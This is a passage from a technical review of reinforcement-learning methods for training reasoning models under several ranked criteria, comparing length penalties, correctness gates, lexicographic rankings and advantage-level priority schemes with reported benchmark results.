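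Most of the text a model writes appears to be unnecessary on problems it nearly always solves. Compared with reinforcement learning without a length term, Arora and Zanette's method with α at 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME. He et al. sampled 64 responses per problem from three Qwen3 models and found that length made little difference to accuracy on problems with success rates above 75%, or on those at 25% or below. In between, accuracy was highest at about the average length of a correct response. This is only a correlation, since a response may be long because the model was already struggling. But it suggests that shortening responses to the hardest problems also loses little accuracy, because the model usually fails them at any length.

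Some developers therefore penalise length more on easier problems. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a penalty for exceeding a length budget. The penalty grows with the model's success rate on the problem and is switched off in some training phases. Liu and colleagues tried a version of DLER that lowers the limit to 2,000 tokens for problems the model solves more than half the time. The 7B model's responses became 10% shorter, and accuracy barely changed on four of the five benchmarks. But accuracy on AIME fell from 55.6% to 53.9%, so the pressure to keep responses short on easy problems seems to have carried over to hard ones.

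A test's token limit can also make shortening look better than it is. In the CARE experiments, which stopped responses at 16,384 tokens, the original Qwen3-8B scored 45.7% on AIME 2025 and the trained model scored 53.9%. When Wu and colleagues let the original model write more, it averaged 17,900 tokens and scored 65.8%. The sampling settings may have differed, but much of CARE's gain on this test probably came from finishing before the cut-off. Users with the same limit would still benefit from that gain, but the original model may be more accurate for users without one.

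Short reasoning has another advantage when time is limited, because a model can make several attempts at once. DLER's 7B model produced 256 responses to an AIME problem in 85 seconds on one GPU, while the original model took 93 seconds to produce one. At least one of the 256 responses was correct for 83.3% of the problems, but the user needs a way to recognise the correct response to benefit from this.

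Average accuracy can also hide a loss on problems that a model solves only occasionally. Wu and colleagues applied their recipe to six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and none had lower average accuracy on AIME 2025 afterwards. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 65.8% to 67.1% while its responses shrank from 17,900 tokens to 12,800. But the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts fell for three of the four largest models, including the 30B model, where it fell from 83.3% to 76.7%. That drop is only two of the test's 30 problems, so it could be chance.

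## How is priority for correctness built into the reward or the update?

A length term does less damage if a response has to be correct before its length counts. The simplest way to arrange this is a correctness gate, which pays the reward for a lower criterion only when the final answer is right. Other methods sort the responses by priority, or protect correctness at the stage where the training algorithm turns rewards into advantages. (A priority order can also determine which teacher model corrects a response, as in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which the next section covers.)

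### The correctness gate

Liu and colleagues give the general form of a gate. A reward r_k counts only if a more important reward r_l reaches a threshold t:

gated r_k = r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

With c again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s for brevity, the total reward becomes

c + λcs = c(1 + λs)

With a gated reward, a wrong answer gets 0 at any length, and a right one gets between 1 and 1 + λ. Arora and Zanette's reward and L1-Max both have this property. Unlike the ungated sum, the gated reward ranks every right answer above every wrong one even if λ is 1 or more. The same gate can apply to a score for reasoning quality, which a later section covers.

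The GDPO experiments on mathematics gave equal rewards for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a short wrong answer earned as much as a long right one. Liu and colleagues then retrained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers, which lowered the reward for a short wrong answer to 0.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over limit | AMC accuracy | Olympiad accuracy | MATH accuracy |
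|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 82.9% | 58.2% | 93.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 60.2% | 94.1% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 59.1% | 93.2% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 59.7% | 93.9% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 60.8% | 93.9% |

With GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, which is higher than before training, but the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, AIME accuracy rose by 3.1 points and the share of overlong responses by 27.1 points, while accuracy fell by about a point on each of the other three benchmarks in the table. AIME has only 30 problems, so the size of these gains is uncertain. However, the training curves also changed in the expected direction, with correctness now dipping only slightly before it recovered.

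Comparing expected rewards shows why the gate loosens the limit mostly on hard problems. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p_long when its attempt exceeds the limit and p_short when its attempt stays within the limit. Without the gate, the expected reward is p_long for a long attempt and p_short + λ for a short one. Shortening therefore raises the expected reward unless it lowers the success rate by more than λ, and at λ = 1 it always raises it. With the gate, the expected reward for a short attempt is (1 + λ) × p_short, so shortening raises the expected reward only if p_short is greater than p_long / (1 + λ).

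Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time with long responses, and the length weight is 0.25. Without the gate, the model would gain by writing a short wrong answer, because its reward would be 0.25, compared with an average of 0.20 for long responses. With the gate, shortening responses raises the average reward only if the success rate stays above 16%.

This may also be why the weights became easier to use. Liu and colleagues found that lowering the gated length reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses on both AIME and MATH, whereas changing the ungated weights had erratic effects. Under the formula above, shortening responses at a weight of 1.0 raises the total reward only if the model keeps more than 50% of its success rate. This threshold rises to 57%, 67% and 80% at the three lower weights.

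The gate also makes correctness more valuable, because being right now adds 2 to a short response's reward instead of 1. But that doesn't seem to account for the whole improvement, since Liu and colleagues found that models trained with a gate did better on the prioritised criterion than models trained only with a larger weight on it.

### Gates for partly correct answers

In some tasks, an answer can be partly correct. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The main reward is F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma first added a bonus for answers whose words appear in the retrieved passages, and subtracted penalties for extra searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls.

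This five-part sum rose to about 0.50 by step 1,000, but the share of held-out questions the model answered exactly right fell from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9% at step 1,000. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected truncation was the cause and doubled the maximum response length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma then put the four secondary terms behind a smooth gate, where σ is the sigmoid function:

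reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (bonus − penalties)

The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 at an F1 of 0.3 and 0.73 at an F1 of 1. The practical benefit of this smooth gate is probably that partially correct answers receive part of the secondary reward. Verma argues that it makes updates more stable by keeping the reward differentiable, but policy-gradient methods such as GRPO never differentiate the reward. They use only its value for each response.

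The evidence for this gate is fairly weak. Verma reports only that a comparison run with the same terms and no gate survived but did worse. Many of the early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, which Verma later found too few to rank checkpoints reliably. Even with 500 questions per dataset, two later evaluations of the same model averaged 30.8% and 23.1%.

Verma also warns that a gate gives no signal when almost every answer is wrong, so developers may need supervised training or easier problems first. When the penalties for wasteful searching are gated, they lower the score of a right answer but not of a completely wrong one. The right answer still scores higher as long as the penalties are small, but the reward doesn't directly discourage wasteful searching on questions the model can't answer.

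### How much accuracy a gated policy can lose

A gate puts correctness first when it ranks single responses, but training maximises the average reward of the whole policy. Take the gated reward c(1 + 0.5s) and two policies, with mean brevity measured over their correct answers:

| Policy | Accuracy | Mean brevity | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.80 × 1.1 = 0.88 |
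| Shorter | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.975 |

Training favours the shorter policy even though it gets five more problems in every hundred wrong. It would still favour that policy if the policy's accuracy were anywhere above 67.7%.

The gate does limit how much accuracy can be lost. A policy with accuracy a receives an average reward between a and a(1 + λ), so shorter answers can't make up for losing more than λ/(1 + λ) of the original accuracy. With λ at 0.5, that is a third, so accuracy could fall from 80% to 53%. The ungated reward c + 0.5s could offset a fall from 80% to 30%.

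When λ is 0.02, the gated limit is about 2% of the original accuracy, so a small weight behind a gate works much like slack. This holds only for the raw reward, because when every answer in a group is correct, the gate is open for all of them and GRPO's normalisation still cancels λ.

### Correct answers with negative advantages

A correct answer can have a negative advantage even without that division. In *Think Twice*, a report on two small language models, Vollmer (2026) used a gated reward that gave 0 to wrong answers, 1 to correct answers no longer than the median length of the group's correct answers, and 0.5 to longer correct answers. If 12 of a group's 16 answers are correct, six earn 1 and six earn 0.5, so the group mean is 0.5625. The six longer correct answers are 0.0625 below the mean, so training makes them less likely.

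Vollmer proved when this happens. If a fraction p of the group is correct, a fraction q of the correct answers are short, and long correct answers earn 1 − λ, then the long ones have a negative advantage exactly when

p > (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − q))

With λ and q both at 0.5, the threshold is two thirds correct, which a group of 16 answers first exceeds at 11. Lowering λ to 0.1 raises the threshold to about 95%. No positive λ removes the problem, because in an all-correct group the longer answers always score below the mean reward.

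On an easy problem, this may be what a developer wants, since the model has shorter ways to reach the same answer. The risk is that the model also learns to write less on harder problems. Vollmer saw signs of this in a ten-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics and science. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 43.9% to 34.3% between steps 40 and 78, and its median response shrank from 1,122 tokens to 676. Vollmer attributes the fall to the growing number of groups above the two-thirds threshold.

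The proposed fix replaces any negative advantage on a correct answer with zero. Vollmer trained three other specialist models with this clamp but didn't rerun the one that had declined, so neither the diagnosis nor the fix has been tested directly. The clamp also can't remove all the pressure against long answers. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so making short correct answers more likely leaves less probability for all other responses.

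Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, find another problem with gated length penalties, which is that wrong answers lower the baseline against which a correct answer's length is compared. They analyse a reward of 1 − γn for a correct answer of n tokens and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose γ is 0.0001, four of 16 rollouts are correct, and the correct ones average 6,000 tokens. A correct answer of average length earns 0.4 and the group mean is 0.1, so its advantage before any division is 0.3, compared with 0.75 without the length term. Because the 12 wrong answers contribute zeros to the average, the 6,000-token answer is penalised as if the baseline were 1,500 tokens.

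Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline. The dilution weakens the reward for solving problems that need long answers. It doesn't affect the comparison between two correct answers to the same problem, whose advantages still differ by γ times the difference in length.

Their method, DDCA, therefore compares the length of each correct answer only with the other correct answers. It calculates the advantage for correctness separately and subtracts

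β × (share of the group that is correct) × (length score − average length score of the other correct answers)

The length score rises from 0 to 1 with length, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Wrong answers have no length term. The length terms cancel out across the correct answers, so they no longer reduce the average credit for being right. The multiplier also weakens the pressure to shorten answers on hard problems.

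On a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, DDCA kept the accuracy that reinforcement learning without a length term had gained:

| Training | Mean accuracy, four benchmarks | Mean tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 6,612 | 81.2% | 1,683 |
| No length term | 68.1% | 6,061 | 85.1% | 1,921 |
| GRPO with linear length penalty | 64.6% | 4,747 | 76.1% | 421 |
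| DDCA | 68.5% | 4,908 | 85.0% | 1,211 |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation seems to explain the linear penalty's poor results better than dilution does. Dilution should be worst on hard problems, where most rollouts are wrong, but the largest loss was on GSM8K, the easiest of the four benchmarks. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the length term in all-correct groups, which are more common on easy problems. DDCA doesn't divide its advantages this way, so comparing it with the linear penalty doesn't separate the effect of the division from that of dilution. DDCA can also still give a long correct answer a negative advantage, since the advantage for correctness shrinks to zero as the group approaches 100% correct.

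### Sorting the group lexicographically

A developer can sort the responses by priority and base each one's reward on its rank instead of adding scores. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RLRR. It puts correct answers ahead of wrong ones, sorts the correct answers by length in bins of 2,048 tokens, and uses a reward model's ranking to order responses within a bin. If lengths in the same bin didn't count as equal, the reward model would almost never affect the order of correct answers.

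In one version of RLRR, the rank r adds a small bonus to the correctness score c:

c + 0.1 × tanh(r_max / r − 1)

Tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the bonus is close to 0.1 for the highest-ranked response and 0 for the lowest-ranked. Every correct answer therefore scores at least 1 and every wrong one less than 0.1. Unlike a gate, this rule distinguishes between wrong answers, because the reward model ranks them too. The model being trained can learn from a group in which every attempt failed, but how much it learns depends on how well the reward model ranks those attempts.

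Niu and colleagues also limit the advantages after calculating them. A correct answer's advantage can't go below −0.001, and a wrong answer's can't go above +0.001. This is almost the same as Vollmer's clamp, but adds a matching limit for wrong answers. The limits matter most in uniform groups, where even a bonus of 0.1 could otherwise produce large advantages.

On eight mathematics benchmarks, RLRR averaged 55.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 65.9% with an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 53.4% and 62.9% for GRPO. RLRR also produced shorter responses with both models. In a separate test on six benchmarks, leaving correctness out of the sorting lowered average accuracy from 47.1% to 45.7%. Leaving out length, the second-ranked criterion, hardly changed accuracy, at 47.2%, but lengthened the average response by about 5%, from 6,013 tokens to 6,317.

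### A reward that is lexicographic in name only

A reward can be labelled as a priority order without following one. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write research proposals, which have no single correct answer. A judge model marks nine checklist items as passed or failed. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, treatment of risks, and a testable method. The other four are writing, innovation, length and layout.

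The paper describes its reward as lexicographic, with a strict hierarchy in which primary objectives come first. The formula is:

- the number of primary passes, if there are at least four
- the number of passes on all nine items, if there are fewer than four primary passes

A proposal with three primary and four secondary passes therefore earns 7, while one that passes all five primary items and no secondary ones earns 5. The last column of the table shows a simple alternative that follows the priority order by giving each primary pass more weight than all four secondary passes together.

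| Primary passes | Secondary passes | EvoIdeator reward | 5 × primary + secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If a proposal passes three primary items and all four secondary items, fixing a fourth primary item lowers its reward from 7 to 4. A proposal that passes no primary items can score as high as one that passes four. The formula gives secondary items full weight until a proposal is nearly sound and then ignores them, so the reward can drop at the threshold, which discourages the model from crossing it.

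The trained model seems to have stayed mostly below the threshold. On the test set, its first drafts passed about 1.5 primary items on average and its revised drafts about 3.2. (A different judge model scored these drafts, so the counts during training may have differed.) The reward was therefore probably close to an equally weighted sum for most proposals.

*EvoIdeator* interprets its model's strong scores on primary items and weaker scores on innovation and length as the expected effect of prioritising scientific rigour. But compared with the untrained model's revised drafts, innovation improved from 41% to 47% and writing from 92% to 99%. Only length compliance fell, from 33% to 18%. An equally weighted sum could easily also produce this pattern, since longer proposals have more room to satisfy the other items.

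### Limiting the lower criterion in the update

Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, apply the priority to advantages instead of rewards. They start from methods that compute one advantage for the main criterion and another for an auxiliary criterion, then add them. If the two have opposite signs and the auxiliary advantage is large enough, the sum has the opposite sign to the main advantage. Training then reinforces a wrong answer because it is short, or suppresses a correct one because it is long. They call this advantage priority inversion. Lowering α, the weight on the auxiliary advantage, makes it rarer but can't rule it out.

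Their method, PAPO (Primary Advantage Policy Optimization), uses a different formula when the two advantages conflict. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the combined advantage is:

- A_main + α × A_aux, if the signs agree or either advantage is zero
- A_main × [1 − tanh(α|A_aux| / |A_main|)], if the signs are opposite

The factor in square brackets is always between 0 and 1, so a conflicting auxiliary advantage can shrink the main one but can't reverse its sign.

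Suppose a wrong answer has a main advantage of −0.5 and an auxiliary advantage of +2 for being short, with a weight α of 0.5 on the auxiliary advantage. The weighted sum is −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = +0.5, so training would make the wrong answer more likely. Under PAPO, the combined advantage is −0.5 × (1 − tanh 2), or about −0.02. Training would then make the wrong answer less likely, but only slightly, so the lower-priority criterion can still cancel most of the signal from the higher-priority one.

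The main advantage is zero when every answer in a group is right or every answer is wrong. In these groups PAPO uses the first formula, which leaves only the auxiliary advantage. When all the answers are right, length breaks the tie, as a priority order requires. When all are wrong, training makes short wrong answers more likely, which a gate would prevent. PAPO then normalises the combined advantages within the group, so α cancels in both cases, just as a small length weight does under GRPO.

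That final normalisation can reverse signs in mixed groups too. Yuan and colleagues prove that correct answers always stay ahead of wrong ones in the same group, but a correct answer can still end up below zero. They don't count this as priority inversion, because subtracting the mean moves the reference point for the whole group. The effect on training is the same, however. Consider two short correct answers, one long correct answer and one short wrong answer, with equal weights on correctness and length:

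| Rollout | Advantages added | Gated reward with GRPO | Gated reward with Vollmer's clamp | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short (two rollouts) | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Correct, long | −1.00 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Wrong, short | −1.00 | −1.51 | −1.51 | −1.51 |

On correctness alone, the long correct answer would get an advantage of +0.58. Adding the two advantages gives both it and the wrong answer −1.00. PAPO gives the long correct answer a much higher advantage than the wrong one but still makes it less likely. A simple gate has almost exactly the same effect, and only the clamp does not make the long correct answer less likely.

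The two methods differ more in how they treat wrong answers. A gate gives every wrong answer in the group the same advantage, while PAPO penalises long wrong answers more than short ones. Yuan and colleagues consider it useful to distinguish between wrong answers. It is doubtful that distinguishing them by length helps, since several of the collapsed runs described in the previous section also rewarded short wrong answers.

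### How PAPO performed

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, with correctness as the main criterion and a limit of 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary one. They tested it on six benchmarks with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and gives one response per problem, and with sampling, which gives several different responses. The table shows averages over the benchmarks.

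| Training | Greedy accuracy | Greedy responses within limit | Sampled accuracy | Sampled responses within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 52.5% | 96.9% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 52.3% | 97.7% |
| PAPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 60.0% | 89.9% |

With greedy decoding, PAPO was best on both criteria. With sampling, it was still the most accurate but exceeded the limit more often than GRPO or GDPO. On AIME 2024, for example, PAPO's accuracy was 63.3% and GRPO's was 44.7%, but 77.3% of PAPO's responses stayed within the limit, compared with 90.7% of GRPO's. The sampling results are probably the better guide, since people usually run reasoning models with sampling. This trade-off resembles the effect of the gate in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the model also gained accuracy on AIME by using more tokens.

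The averages give small tests a lot of weight. The two AIME sets have 30 problems each and the AMC set has 40, yet together they make up half of each average. They also account for about three quarters of PAPO's 8.9-point lead over GRPO with greedy decoding. If every problem counted equally, that lead would be about five points. On the two largest benchmarks, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, PAPO led by 5.4 and 4.3 points with greedy decoding but only 1.3 and 1.5 points with sampling.

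Yuan and colleagues also tested PAPO with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to estimate an advantage for every token. They gave the critic separate outputs for correctness and length, then applied the PAPO formula token by token. Average greedy accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 43.6% for PPO trained on the sum of the two rewards. In a test of each part's effect, the new critic alone raised accuracy by 1.2 points, and adding the PAPO formula raised it by another 5.4.

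The tool-use result comes from a much larger test, with 2,700 tasks. The main criterion was a correct answer, and the auxiliary one was few tool calls. PAPO reached 89.9% accuracy and GRPO 87.7%, both with an average of 0.33 calls per task. GDPO averaged fewer calls, 0.25, and reached 86.9%. PAPO's gain in accuracy is smaller than in mathematics, but here it made no more calls than GRPO.

None of these comparisons shows whether PAPO is better than a gate. Yuan and colleagues call GDPO a gating method, but they describe their GDPO runs as using correctness and length as separate rewards, with no condition linking them. A gated run would have been the most useful baseline, especially since a gate and PAPO give nearly identical advantages in the group of four worked out above.

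## What happens to the criteria at the bottom of a priority order?

Gates and rankings protect correctness by restricting when the other criteria can affect training. A lower criterion matters only among rollouts that tie on every criterion above it. When such ties are rare, the model learns little from that criterion, even though it is part of the reward.

### How a lower criterion loses its signal

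Exact ties become rare once a higher criterion has a fine scale, as the example with four rollouts showed. Measurement noise also makes them rare. Suppose a judge model's scores vary slightly from one reading to the next, and it gives 0.74 and 0.76 to two equally sound solutions. A strict order then ranks the second solution higher even if it is twice as long, so the ranking depends on random error when it should depend on length.

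Correctness is a better top criterion in this respect, because all right answers tie. But a group needs at least two right answers before a gated criterion has anything to compare. If only one rollout in the group is right, GRPO gives it the same advantage whether it is long or short. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least two right answers among G rollouts is

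1 − (1 − p)^G − G × p × (1 − p)^(G−1)

Correctness itself provides a signal whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of this as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that an answer is right and G is the group size. The table compares the two probabilities for groups of eight.

| Accuracy on the problem | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Groups with at least two right answers |
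|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 57% | 19% |
| 50% | 99% | 96% |
| 90% | 57% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 8% | almost 100% |

At an accuracy of 10%, three times as many groups provide a signal about correctness as about length. At 1%, the case Verma warns about, a gated criterion can act in only about one group in 370. PAPO, Yuan and colleagues' method, keeps some signal at such low accuracy because, unlike a gate, it also compares wrong answers with each other.

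Longer priority orders make the problem worse. Suppose a rollout fails each of five criteria 30% of the time, independently. Only 24% of rollouts pass the first four and reach the fifth (0.7⁴). If training corrects only the first failure in each rollout, it corrects the five criteria in 30%, 21%, 15%, 10% and 7% of rollouts, respectively, and the remaining 17% pass all five. The first criterion gets about four times as many corrections as the fifth, although the model is equally bad at both.

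Theoretical guarantees are also weaker for lower-priority criteria. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) studies a simpler problem, in which an algorithm makes repeated choices under ranked criteria and learns from the results. Its upper bound on the reward lost on the i-th criterion is proportional to 1 + w + … + w^(i−1), where w measures how strongly the priority order affects the lower criteria. Every criterion has the same bound if w is 0, but the fifth criterion's bound is five times the first's if w is 1 and 31 times if w is 2. Actual losses may be much smaller.

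### Slack, saturation and correlation

Slack, the loss on a higher criterion that still counts as a tie, makes ties common again. The algorithms in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* always use a tolerance above zero for this kind of reason. But slack doesn't necessarily help the criterion at the bottom. Take two policies under an order of accuracy, then quality, then brevity:

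| Policy | Accuracy | Quality | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 79.5% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A strict order selects A because it is more accurate. With a slack of one percentage point, the two policies tie on accuracy, and B is selected for its higher quality. Quality, the second criterion, improves, but brevity falls from 0.90 to 0.10. This is probably why the paper's limit on the loss from an arbitrary tolerance covers only the top two criteria.

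Thresholds have a different weakness. Tercan and Prabhu point out that if some policy meets every threshold at once, the order of the criteria stops mattering. If none does, one has to find how many criteria, counting from the top, a single policy can satisfy, for example by adding their thresholds as constraints one at a time until no policy meets them all. Training then focuses on the first criterion that can't reach its threshold, and the criteria below it again matter only when policies tie exactly on that one.

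A lower criterion also regains its signal when the model becomes good at the higher one. In the table for groups of eight, a rise in accuracy from 10% to 90% leaves the signal for correctness unchanged but gives a gated criterion correct answers to compare in almost every group. Some developers therefore train in stages. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, first break hard problems into sub-questions and reward partial progress, then add a reward for reasoning quality that applies only to correct answers. They argue that using both rewards from the start would apply the quality reward before there were enough correct rollouts to compare. Qwen3-8B averaged 55.8% accuracy after ordinary GRPO, 65.9% after the first stage and 66.4% after the second. The second stage also cut the average response from 6,948 tokens to 5,815.

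*EvoIdeator* does nearly the opposite. Its reward ignores the secondary items when a proposal meets nearly all the primary ones, which is exactly when a priority order would let the secondary items decide.

A weighted sum can imitate a priority order's shift from a mastered criterion to the next. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each criterion's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the criterion's average reward as a share of the possible range and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. With correctness at 90%, brevity at 30% and γ at 1, weights that both start at 1 become 0.1 and 0.7. In mathematics runs, this method was more accurate than GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, in 12 of 15 benchmark comparisons.

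However, the adjustment doesn't account for the criteria's rank. A constraint would stop correctness from falling again after its weight has dropped, but the adjustment doesn't. It also treats the distance to the maximum score as room for improvement, so a criterion that has stalled at 30% keeps a large weight even if the model can't do any better.

The lower criterion loses its signal again once nearly all responses satisfy it. When 99% of responses meet a length limit, for example, few groups contain a violation to learn from. Zheng and colleagues show that under GDPO, the sum of a reward's squared advantages over a batch is proportional to the share of groups in which rollouts differ on that reward. At step 40 of their mathematics runs, the sum for length was 31% to 46% of the sum for correctness.

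DARA gives more weight to rewards that vary in fewer groups. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, its two variants reached 99% compliance with a 4,000-token limit at steps 50 and 56, while GDPO took 142 steps. The faster variant averaged 56.0% accuracy at step 50, compared with 57.5% for GDPO. The other variant, which amplifies only positive advantages, reached 58.3%. All three were well below the original model's 64.7%.

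Correlation between criteria can matter as much as any of these adjustments. If the same 70% of rollouts pass all four gates in the chain above, 70% reach the fifth criterion instead of 24%. If the failures are spread so that every rollout fails at least one gate, none reach it. If 70% pass the first gate and those rollouts pass each of the other three 90% of the time, 51% reach the fifth. A lower criterion can also improve without any signal of its own, as a by-product of training on a higher one.

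### A chain of specialist models

In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026), Jang, Campos and Qi compared priority orders of three and five criteria with weighted sums and a correctness gate. Their method, LMOPD, trains a separate specialist model for each of several rewards, then combines their abilities in one student model through on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, a specialist acts as teacher by giving its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This provides a signal at every token, even when all the rollouts in a group have the same reward.

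All the models started from an internal Cohere model with about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. The training used three kinds of reward for mathematics problems:

- Correctness is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Reasoning quality is the average of four scores from a judge model, Gemma 4, for valid steps, verification, clarity and efficiency.
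- Conciseness is 1 − 0.5 × L / (16,384 + L) for a response of L tokens, so 4,000 tokens score 0.90 and 16,384 tokens score 0.75.

Jang and colleagues trained each candidate specialist for 300 steps of reinforcement learning. The specialist trained only on correctness was a weaker teacher than those trained on overall reasoning quality or on valid steps, probably because the judge's scores gave more detailed feedback. They therefore used a reasoning specialist to teach correctness too. They left out a clarity specialist because training had barely improved its clarity.

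For each prompt, the student generates eight rollouts, and LMOPD checks each one against the criteria in order of priority. A rollout fails a discrete criterion if it scores below the maximum acceptable value, and a continuous one if it scores below the group's average. The specialist for the first failed criterion becomes the teacher for that rollout. A wrong answer therefore always goes to the correctness specialist, even if all eight answers are wrong and GRPO would provide no training signal. If a rollout passes every check, the student's own probabilities are the target, so training barely changes them.

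Choosing the teacher by priority doesn't prevent a conciseness specialist from discouraging something useful, such as a check. LMOPD therefore also compares the specialists' corrections at each token. A correction is a list of the differences between a specialist's log-probabilities and the student's, shifted so that the average under the student's probabilities is zero. Let d be the chosen specialist's correction and c that of a higher-priority specialist. If their inner product d·c is negative, LMOPD replaces d with

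d − (d·c / c·c) × c

Suppose the student is equally likely to continue with "Check", "Therefore" or "Wait". The higher-priority specialist's correction for these words is (+1, −1, 0), and the conciseness specialist's is (−0.5, +1, −0.5). Their inner product is −1.5, so the formula changes the conciseness correction to (+0.25, +0.25, −0.5). The new correction still makes "Wait" less likely, but it no longer favours "Therefore" over "Check".

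This projection is approximate. It gives very unlikely words as much influence as likely ones, and a later step can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed. Jang and colleagues describe the method as a local heuristic that doesn't guarantee a lexicographic optimum.

They measure success by retained gain, the share of a specialist's improvement that the combined model keeps:

retained gain = (combined model − starting model) / (best specialist − starting model)

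A value of 100% matches the specialist, 0% matches the starting model, and a negative value is worse than before training.

### Two specialists and three criteria

The first experiment ranked correctness above reasoning quality and conciseness. A "capability" specialist was the teacher for correctness and reasoning quality, and a second specialist was the teacher for conciseness. Jang and colleagues tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a 2025 Harvard–MIT competition, with 50 responses to each problem.

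They compared LMOPD with three alternatives. The first averaged the specialists' parameters. The second, GDPO, used separate rewards for the three criteria. The third, a correctness gate, gave wrong answers a reward of 0 and right answers an equally weighted average of the three rewards. All columns in the table except the first show retained gain.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy gain | Quality gain | Conciseness gain |
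|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Capability specialist | 74.4% | 100% | 100% | 39.2% |
| Conciseness specialist | 71.1% | 0.8% | −20.4% | 100% |
| LMOPD | 74.5% | 102.9% | 103.3% | 46.9% |
| Averaged parameters, 1:1 | 73.1% | 61.2% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| Averaged parameters, 2:1 for capability | 73.5% | 72.7% | 84.3% | 44.4% |
| Correctness gate | 73.4% | 70.0% | 40.2% | 49.1% |
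| GDPO, equal weights | 55.9% | −457.9% | −154.4% | 355.8% |
| GDPO, 25:1:1 for correctness | 70.0% | −31.5% | −2.4% | 90.5% |

LMOPD kept all of the capability specialist's gains in accuracy and reasoning quality. It also seems to have kept nearly half the gain in conciseness, but the capability specialist already had 39.2% of that gain without training on the conciseness reward. This is probably in part because the judge's efficiency score penalises padding and repetition. The conciseness specialist therefore added at most about eight percentage points. The raw conciseness scores were 0.7980 for LMOPD and 0.7959 for the capability specialist, a difference equivalent to shortening one response from about 11,300 tokens to 11,100.

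The conciseness specialist was rarely used as the teacher. Jang and colleagues report that only 0.6% of rollouts had a higher-priority correction to project against. With these two specialists, that can happen only when a rollout goes to the conciseness specialist, so it taught about 120 of the 20,480 training rollouts. The quality check was probably the cause. If passing it required a perfect score, few rollouts would have qualified, because the judge's instructions reserve full marks on all the style criteria for rare textbook solutions.

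Random assignment of teachers had the opposite effect, retaining 72.8% of the gain in conciseness but only 30.4% of the gain in accuracy and 46.8% in quality. The priority order protected the top criteria largely by giving the capability specialist almost all the rollouts. Projection had so few rollouts to act on that it could hardly have contributed. Without it, the three retained gains were 95.3%, 97.3% and 43.5%.

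GDPO with equal weights reduced the average response from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and accuracy from 71.1% to 55.9%. Increasing the weight on correctness to 5 raised accuracy only to 60.7%. A weight of 25 raised it to 70.0%, with an average response of 13,300 tokens.

Comparing GDPO with LMOPD doesn't isolate the effect of using weights rather than priorities, because GDPO's conciseness reward also applied to wrong answers. The gated baseline and the conciseness specialist earned that reward only for correct answers. With this gate, equal weights gave an accuracy of 73.4%, within about a point of LMOPD, so the missing gate probably explains most of the accuracy difference between GDPO and LMOPD.

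### Four specialists and five criteria

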